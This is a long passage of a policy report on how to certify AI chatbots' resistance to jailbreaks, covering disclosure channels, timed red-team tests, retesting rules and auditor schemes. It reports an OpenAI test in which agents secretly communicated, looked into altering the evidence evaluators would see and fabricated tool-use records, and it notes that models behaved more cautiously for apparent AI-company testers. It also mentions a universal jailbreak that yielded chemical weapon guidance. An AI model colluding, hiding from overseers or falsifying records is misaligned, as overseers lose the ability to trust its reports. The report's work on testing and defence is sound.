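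In practice, attackers may not end up using the weakest model. They may not know which one it is, may lack the skill to run an open-weight model, or may give up after a few refusals. Public rankings help buyers avoid poorly protected models, but they also help attackers find them. It's hard to know how often people switch, since a developer that bans a user normally cannot see where that person goes next. The argument that attackers will switch rests mainly on how easy switching is, and much less on observed cases.

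### Why known weaknesses may stay open

Outside researchers often find jailbreaks before the developer does, but they may have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the main developers' arrangements in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete reporting channel.

| Developer and subject | How to report a jailbreak | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
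| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattack with Fable 5 | Open to anyone | Unpaid; researchers must agree the timing of publication |
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No way to describe the method, and no guaranteed reply |
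| SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok | Email address | No commitment to respond |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks are out of scope |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the SpaceXAI address, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, reported a universal jailbreak to several developers. According to Futurism, some did not respond and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes.

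Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that legal risk may explain some of this silence. If a company records that it knew about a dangerous weakness, a victim's lawyer could use the record to show negligence. This is plausible, but an understaffed team could equally explain an unanswered email. Google says it does not run a disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

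Researchers also have reasons not to disclose jailbreaks. Searching for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use, and legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement may also be unable to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help an attacker. But an agreement that never expires keeps the information from buyers and governments long after that danger has passed.

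Even when a report gets through, the developer usually decides how serious it is. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In his experience, they listen but dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs. He and Barton-Cooper have a professional interest in better access for outside testers, but their account of the reporting rules is still useful because it quotes the programmes' own terms.

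An older arrangement in software security could help. Since 1988 an American coordination centre, CERT/CC, has taken reports of software flaws, contacted every affected company and arranged for the flaws to be made public after a limited time for repairs. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Developers can still choose not to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also agreed to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though outsiders cannot see how much they share.

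### Whether better ratings reduce harm

No published data appear to show that better-rated barriers or AI safeguards lead to less harm. One difficulty with barriers is that attacks are rare. Aviv reports more than 200 violent ramming attacks worldwide in 25 years, or about eight a year. If one attack in ten involved a rated barrier, ten years of records would contain about eight such attacks and 72 others. Death tolls range from none to 86, so even if rated barriers halved the average, eight cases would probably be too few to show it.

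A simple comparison could also be biased. Owners tend to put the strongest barriers where they expect the worst attacks, which could make good barriers look ineffective. An attacker who sees bollards and gives up also leaves no record. Official findings are not always public. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Louisiana's attorney general completed a report on the New Orleans attack but withheld it for security reasons.

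The case for barrier ratings rests on physics. A properly installed copy of a tested bollard should stop a similar truck, and a stopped truck cannot reach the people behind the bollard. The case for AI safeguards depends on less certain steps. A refused user might find another jailbreak, switch to another model, or proceed without AI. A user who gets an answer might still fail to carry out an attack.

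Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would publish how many jailbreaks each model has, how serious they are and how long they take to fix. That would show whether models with better test results also have fewer problems after release. Linking test results to harm would also require investigators of actual crimes to record which AI systems the offender tried, which ones refused and whether any help the offender got made a difference.

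## What a certificate for AI safeguards could state, and who could issue it

### An example certificate

Until investigators keep records that link test results to harm, buyers will have to judge AI safeguards by the tests alone. A certificate could put the most useful results on one page. The chatbot and all the figures in the example below are fictional.

| Item | Entry (all fictional) |
|---|---|
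| Model | Example 4.2, build of 22 March 2027 |
| Product | The developer's own chat app |
| Safeguard settings | Input filter 7.1 and output filter 7.3; account monitoring on for the timed attack, off for the fixed one |
| Subject | Biological weapons |
| Fixed attacks, published | 1,000 tried, 0 universal jailbreaks |
| Fixed attacks, secret | 3,000 tried, 0 universal jailbreaks; at most 0.1% of the pool would work (95% confidence) |
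| Attack teams | Two teams of three specialists, each with its own software, $10,000 of model use and a view of every filter decision |
| Timed attack, first round | Team A found a universal jailbreak after 52 person-hours; Team B found none in 120 |
| Timed attack, after repair | Neither team found one in 40 person-hours |
| Effort rating | 40 person-hours |
| Legitimate requests wrongly refused | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
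| Validity | 1 April to 30 June 2027, for this build and these settings only |

The certificate covers one subject in one product, because a model's protection can differ greatly between subjects and between the apps that use it.

A buyer needs the fixed attacks to compare chatbots and the timed attack to judge resistance to skilled people who adapt.

The upper bound of 0.1% comes from applying the rule of three to the 3,000 secret attacks only. The developer may have trained its filters on the published attacks, so results on those are weak evidence about the rest of the pool. Failing to block a published attack would still be serious, because anyone could copy it.

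The effort rating fixes the attackers' budget, as LPS 1175 does. The possible ratings are 1, 5, 10, 40 and 120 person-hours, and a product earns the highest one that neither team beat. The top of this scale is well beyond what the AI Security Institute has reported. The models that its experts broke in six or seven hours would earn a rating of 5 person-hours if one person did all the work.

The figure for wrongly refused requests stops a developer from earning a high rating with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. Biologists would write the 2,000 legitimate requests, perhaps about vaccines or laboratory safety. With 2,000 requests, the 3% refusal rate has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

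### From application to listing

A certification body could run the test in seven steps:

1. The developer applies, names the product and subject, and pays a fixed fee. It hands over the design of its safeguards and a list of known jailbreaks.
2. The certification body picks two laboratories by lot from an approved list, leaving out any that helped to build the safeguards.
3. One laboratory runs the fixed attacks. If a published jailbreak works, the test stops there, before the developer has paid for a week of experts.
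4. Both teams attack the product separately and log their hours, including the failures.
5. Team A finds a universal jailbreak and reports it. The developer repairs the safeguards.
6. Both teams study Team A's jailbreak and spend another 40 person-hours each on the repaired version. A laboratory also runs a new draw of fixed attacks and the legitimate requests.
7. The certification body checks the logs and a sample of the grading, then publishes the certificate. After launch, it buys ordinary accounts and repeats some of the attacks, to check that customers get the product that the laboratories tested.

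An hour of testing in the second round is tougher on the product than an hour in the first, because the teams already know the product. But a developer could keep repairing and retesting until the product passed by luck. If a weak product had a 30% chance of passing each round, it would pass at least one of five rounds about 83% of the time. The certificate should therefore list every round, as the example does.

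Testers have to send their secret attacks to the developer's computers, so the attacks do not stay secret for long. A contract could forbid the developer to train on them, but outsiders could not easily check whether it complied. The certification body would therefore use new attacks for each test.

If each test used new attacks, a spring test and an autumn test would differ slightly, making their results harder to compare. The body could run both sets of attacks on the same old model to see whether one is harder. If twice as many of the autumn attacks worked on that model, the body would need to adjust a new product's autumn result before comparing it with spring results.

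### Why use two teams?

Adding a second team makes a missed jailbreak less likely. If each team had a 40% chance of finding a given jailbreak in the time allowed, one team would miss it 60% of the time, and two independent teams would both miss it 36% of the time. The benefit is smaller if both teams use the same tools and read the same research, as the laboratories that missed EUCLEAK may have done.

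The certificate should give both teams' results. Team A needed 52 person-hours and Team B had not succeeded after 120, so a buyer who sees both can tell that the result depends heavily on who attacks. If the teams had finished at 50 and 55 hours, a buyer could trust the figure more, though two teams are still a small sample.

Comparing the narrow jailbreaks that two teams find can also help estimate how many they missed. Suppose Team A finds six and Team B finds five, including two of Team A's. Team B has then found a third of Team A's jailbreaks. If it has also found a third of all the narrow jailbreaks, there are about 15 in total, and the teams have missed about six. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

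### Expiry, retesting and withdrawal

An AI certificate needs much tighter rules than a crash rating, such as these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Three months pass | The certificate expires |
| The developer releases a new model | Full test |
| The developer adds a tool, such as web access | New timed attack |
| The developer retrains or adjusts a filter | Short check with 300 secret attacks and a sample of legitimate requests |
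| The developer switches off a safeguard | The certificate ends at once |
| Someone reports a universal jailbreak and the certification body reproduces it | Suspension at once; withdrawal if it still works after 14 days |

The three-month limit has some precedent. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly retesting. Any fixed period is somewhat arbitrary, and many certificates would end sooner when the developer released a new model.

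The short check is a compromise because a developer that retrains its filters daily would otherwise need about 90 full tests in three months. If all 300 attacks in a short check fail, the upper bound on the share of attacks in the pool that would succeed is 1%, ten times the full test's bound. The check would catch an update that badly weakened the filters but could easily miss one new vulnerability.

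An effort rating can be correct even if a universal jailbreak exists, because it is not a guarantee that there are none. But once the finder shares the jailbreak, the certificate badly overstates the protection.

Permanently withdrawing a certificate after a single jailbreak would be too strict, because the AI Security Institute's record of breaking safeguards suggests that the list of certified products might soon be empty. Suspending the certificate gives the developer a strong reason to make repairs quickly. The public list could also show each product's past suspensions and how long they lasted, so that buyers could see how quickly the developer makes repairs, which a laboratory can't measure.

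Developers would have an incentive to keep quiet about jailbreaks, so the scheme would have to require them to forward every credible report to the certification body and let outsiders report to it directly. A competitor might pay people to look for jailbreaks in a rival's product. That would do no harm, and might help, as long as they reported what they found and did not post it online. The rules cannot deal with a jailbreak that a small group finds and keeps secret.

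### Who could do the testing

No existing scheme appears to issue a certificate like the one above, but several cover parts of the work. Some assess the tester, some the developer's management, and some the product itself.

In August 2026, CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, launched an accreditation for firms that test systems built on generative AI. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST examines a firm's expertise, methods, quality controls and tools, and the evidence behind its conclusions. CREST expects a firm to test the whole system, including the data sources and tools connected to the model. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, firms outside CREST can apply, but every applicant must also hold or seek CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attacks on computer systems).

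An accredited firm's client still learns nothing about a particular chatbot until the firm tests it. CREST also assesses the company more than its individual staff. According to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, staff do not need a CREST qualification because assessors can look at their skills and experience instead. That is reasonable for a new field with few qualifications, but the result of a timed attack depends heavily on who carries it out. It would be useful to also examine testers on a chatbot with known weaknesses, similar to Japan's sample smartcards.

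Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* describes a CREST module from July 2026 that could be mistaken, because of its name, for accreditation in testing AI systems. The module covers how testers use AI in their own work, so a firm could hold it without knowing how to test a chatbot. CREST can enforce the module through its complaints and discipline process, and a certificate scheme would need similar powers over its laboratories.

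The European standards body ETSI sets baseline security requirements for AI developers and operators in its standard EN 304 223, which covers AI from design to retirement. Intertek's *ETSI Establish a Baseline Cybersecurity Standard for AI* explains that, under one provision, independent testers with relevant skills should test language models and the applications built on them. Intertek sells such tests, so it has an interest in stressing that provision. The standard could give a developer a reason to commission a test, but requiring independent testing does not by itself make two testers' results comparable.

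*NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) describes a framework for testing the product. The testing company NSS Labs published the framework in March 2026 with support from F5, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Microsoft. The framework covers hostile prompts, data leaks and safeguards on AI agents. It mainly addresses attackers who harm the business running the AI system, whereas the example certificate concerns users who want help harming someone else. A laboratory could use many of the same methods for both.

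AIUC-1 comes closest in form. The American accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC offer it together with a SOC 2 examination of a company's internal controls, so the combined service covers management and includes tests of the product. Desai welcomes it, though she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance.

Two government institutes, the British AI Security Institute and the American CAISI, have the most relevant experience with AI safeguards. They could probably run the timed attack now. But they advise developers and publish selected findings, and do not set a public pass mark.

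Non-profit organisations such as FAR.AI and SecureBio also test products. METR evaluates the most advanced models more broadly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. This access lets METR examine how the company makes decisions as well as how the model behaves, but a broad risk assessment is a different task from measuring how long a filter withstands jailbreaks.

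### What the White House Accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

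The dates came later. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to do the following:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

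A company therefore has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards the auditor would check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing the work, and the commitments are voluntary.

The accord could cover tests of safeguards, but its reported terms do not require them, and Mascellino mentions no jailbreak test, attack budget or pass mark. The controls have to address risks from cyberattack and from biological and chemical threats, so a filter that blocks requests for help with such attacks would seem to be in scope. One auditor could hire specialists to attack the filter for a week, another could confirm that the filter exists, that a manager is responsible for it and that staff review incidents, and both could say they had assessed whether the controls work.

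Desai sees a similar gap in the accord, which does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could fill the gap themselves.

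Anthropic, one of the signatories, has gone further than the accord requires. According to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consultancy Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic and test model safeguards, among other tasks. Anthropic has not said that the work will lead to a rating that buyers could compare with a competitor's.

### State laws on auditors

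American states are also creating a market for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws of 2026:

- Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access and publication.
- California will develop standards for auditors and keep a public registry, and bars anyone outside the registry from offering or conducting an AI audit.
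- Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

The coalition campaigns for such laws and gave evidence on some of them. A yearly audit works better for a company's management, which changes slowly, than for a filter, which may change overnight. California's registry could keep out incompetent firms. But if regulators define an audit too broadly, the registry could deter the independent researchers who find many jailbreaks.

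An earlier Californian law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that companies design their own risk management and publish evidence for it, and public bodies can check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs a stronger system of evaluation. A common safeguard test could supply some of the missing evidence.

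| Scheme or body | What it assesses | What a safeguard certificate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, August 2026 | The tester | A test of the product |
| California's registry | The tester | Agreed standards and a test of the product |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | The system and its management | A common method and rating |
| White House Accord | Management, through its controls | A required attack test |
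| Illinois audits | Mainly management | More frequent tests of the product |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Management and the product | A rating for resistance to misuse |
| AI Security Institute and CAISI | The product | A public rating and rules for retesting |
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks and decisions | A standard test across companies |
| FAR.AI | The product | A timed attack and legitimate requests |

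These bodies could divide the work. CREST or a national accreditation body could check the laboratories, and a government institute could keep the secret attacks and examine the testers. A separate certification body would then issue the certificates. This would separate the jobs that BRE Global combines for LPS 1175.

### Who pays, and who chooses the tester

A barrier's maker usually pays for its crash test, and this seems to cause few problems. A test house that wanted to please its client would have to misreport a distance that anyone can check on film. A timed jailbreak test is much easier to bias, because a team can try less hard and its report of 120 hours without success would look the same as an honest one.

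The choice of tester matters for the same reason. A developer that can choose its laboratory will notice which ones find the fewest jailbreaks, which gives laboratories an incentive to test less thoroughly. Choosing the laboratory by lot removes most of this pressure. Adding a second team also helps, because a careless laboratory risks embarrassment if the other team quickly jailbreaks the product.

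Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. A buyer should know about this interest, though it does not make Accenture's findings wrong.

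In a pooled system, every developer would pay into a fund and the certification body would pay the laboratories, so no developer could reward a particular laboratory. Government funding would end the laboratories' dependence on developers' money, but it would make the scheme depend on public budgets and on whoever is in office. A government may also have an interest in a national AI company or in a model its agencies use.

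One of Anthropic's criteria for evaluators is that they own no shares in the company they evaluate. Desai adds that a testing firm should disclose its commercial relationships before it starts, and that a favourable report from a firm that helped design the controls deserves scrutiny. Strict rules of this kind could leave very few testers, because most people who know how to break AI safeguards have worked for an AI company or want to work for one.

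### Access to unreleased systems

A certificate is most useful on the day a product goes on sale, so the laboratories need access before then. In the example, 120 person-hours is one working week for a team of three, and the second round takes less than two days. The timed attacks and a week for repairs could fit into a month. Depp notes in *Certified Uncertain* that a US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework that gives the government up to 30 days with some models before their wider release. The harder problem is that developers may keep changing their safeguards after the test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

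Evaluators who work inside the company can follow such changes, but they may become too friendly with the staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares her worry. But he thinks auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless.

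A safeguard test can avoid much of this dilemma. The laboratory needs the product, a view of the filters and someone to answer technical questions, but its staff do not need to work in the developer's office. Evaluators who judge how a company makes decisions have a much stronger reason to work there.

Testers should also hide who they are where they can. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found that models behaved differently on the same tasks depending on who they were told was asking. The average effect was small, but models answered more cautiously when told that the person worked for an AI company. A chatbot might therefore look slightly safer to a known tester than to a stranger, which is another reason to repeat some attacks through ordinary accounts.

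### How much to keep secret

A certificate can state how many hours an attack took without describing the attack. Most of the disagreement is about what developers may remove from published findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic and that the company cannot veto them. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

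Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects commercial and political motives to influence what gets redacted. Some redaction is necessary, because a full account of a working jailbreak would help attackers.

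It is easier to settle what to disclose with a certificate than with a long report, because a certificate's contents are fixed in advance. The developer could ask the certification body to withhold the details of a jailbreak, but not the hours of testing, the outcome or the number of rounds. The body could also publish failed applications, which NPSA does not do for barriers. The case for disclosing them is stronger for AI, because a chatbot that fails may already have millions of users.

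### The case for certificates

People who favour certificates argue that they would help buyers. A hospital choosing between three chatbots cannot hire specialists to attack each one for a week, but it could read three certificates. Ian Foo of NSS Labs argues that without rigorous, repeatable tests, claims about security are "just empty promises". Knowles reports that the company's framework should help buyers ask how a supplier tested its controls, who did the work and under what conditions. At present, two suppliers can answer these questions truthfully without giving the buyer anything to compare.

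Certificates could also give developers a reason to improve their safeguards. NTIA thinks a voluntary scheme, if rigorous and independent enough, could promote competition around trustworthy AI. A developer has little commercial reason to spend a year on better filters if customers can't see the difference. If its product has a 1-hour rating and a rival's has a 40-hour rating, its sales team will ask for better filters.

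Regulators also need comparable results. A law that requires "adequate safeguards" leaves people arguing about what is adequate, whereas a public agency can write a minimum rating into a contract. The rating may be imperfect, but the agency has to choose a supplier anyway, and without a common test it would probably rely on reputation and marketing.

### The case for continuous assurance

Depp, who writes for the American legal advocacy group Committee for Justice, thinks certificates encourage the wrong idea of safety, because no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every prompt, user and tool. Much of the relevant knowledge emerges only after the test, when hospitals, banks and criminals start to use the product. Depp therefore thinks developers should build safety into the whole life of a system, monitor the system in use and keep correcting it.

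Depp compares this with the manufacture of medicines. A factory that tests a few pills from each batch can miss variations in ingredients, temperature or contamination. American regulators therefore expect manufacturers to design a reliable process, show that it works and keep checking it during production. Depp wants AI developers to do the same, but does not want an equivalent of the agency that approves new drugs.

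His main example is the OpenAI cybersecurity test of July 2026, in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents found a way to communicate. Some of the agents looked into how to alter the evidence evaluators would see. METR and Redwood Research later found fabricated records of tool use in parts of about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Their investigation took six days on site and used roughly $400,000 of donated model use, and its conclusions were still preliminary.

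Depp also worries that a company whose product passes can advertise the certificate as proof of safety, and that a jury may take it for a government guarantee. An official certificate might also block some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred certain injury claims under state law.

This argument is strong against a certificate that declares a system safe, but weaker against one that expires in June and states only that a named build resisted jailbreaks for 40 hours. Such a certificate does not cover untested uses, and the rules on retesting are themselves a form of continuous assurance. Depp mainly objects to a government licence. He accepts that tests are essential for finding problems, and he thinks a government may properly demand evidence about the systems it buys.

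The OpenAI episode is of only limited relevance to jailbreak tests, where people attack and the model mostly has to refuse. But a laboratory that used AI agents to attack the model or grade its answers could not assume that the agents' records were accurate, and would need people to check a sample.

Continuous assurance also has a weakness, because the developer usually does the monitoring. A buyer who hears that a company constantly improves its safeguards learns little about how good they are today. Drug factories must also meet a legally enforceable minimum, so the example supports outside checks as much as monitoring.

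Even a carefully worded certificate can still create false confidence. An AI scheme could forbid developers to advertise a certificate without stating what was certified, the rating and the expiry date. Some buyers would still treat it as a general mark of approval, as many did with PAS 68, and might then neglect their own monitoring.

### The case for a safety case for each deployment

Others prefer a safety case for each use of a system, because the same safeguards can be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. A 40-hour rating doesn't reflect how many people might attack the system. If two products have the same certificate but one has 100 times as many potential attackers, its expected number of incidents is 100 times as high, all else being equal.

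What the product can do also matters. Depp contrasts a coding assistant that can work only in a disposable test area with an agent that has passwords for critical infrastructure. A single threshold for both would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. A safety case can account for these differences and include evidence that no laboratory produces, such as how quickly staff respond to an alarm.

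The developer or operator usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed. They can choose favourable assumptions about how patient attackers are, which outsiders find hard to check. A buyer choosing between three suppliers would have to compare three long arguments that may have no measure in common. A small business that adds a chatbot to its website is unlikely to write a safety case at all.

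Safety cases and ratings can be used together. A safety case could state that the product is acceptable only while it holds a rating of at least 10 hours for biological misuse. If the certification body suspended the certificate, the product would no longer meet that condition, and the operator would have to restrict it until the developer fixed it. Site owners already use crash ratings similarly.

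### The cost to small developers

The example test took 252 person-hours of expert attack. At an invented rate of $250 an hour, that labor would cost $63,000 for one subject. Four tests a year in each of five subjects would cost $1.26 million, not counting the fixed attacks, grading and fees. A company that can invest $1 billion in evaluation could easily afford this, but a start-up with ten employees could not.

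Depp fears that mandatory certificates would therefore protect large companies from competition. These companies can spread the cost over more customers and can afford to send experts to the committees that write the rules. In 2024, NTIA recorded the same concern from several organisations, which warned that compulsory licences would favour established companies. OpenAI was among the supporters of licences for the most capable future models. Its support is consistent with Depp's theory, though a company might also support licences because it thinks such models are dangerous.

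Keeping the scheme voluntary would only partly help small developers, because they would still need a certificate if governments and large companies bought nothing without one. Desai, who would gain from more assessments, also warns that a process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market.

A scheme could reduce the burden by requiring the full test only for models capable enough to give serious help with the harm in question, and by charging fees according to revenue. It could also let a start-up that builds on a certified model rely on that model's certificate if the start-up leaves the filters unchanged and passes a short check. Smartcard makers already rely on chip certificates in this way, though they risk inheriting a flaw such as EUCLEAK.

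Even with cheaper tests, developers of open-weight models could certify only the chatbots they run themselves, not the unfiltered copies that other people run. Requiring a certificate for release could therefore amount to a ban on capable open-weight models. Some people would welcome a ban and others would consider it a serious loss, but the decision is too large to make by accident in the rules of a testing scheme.
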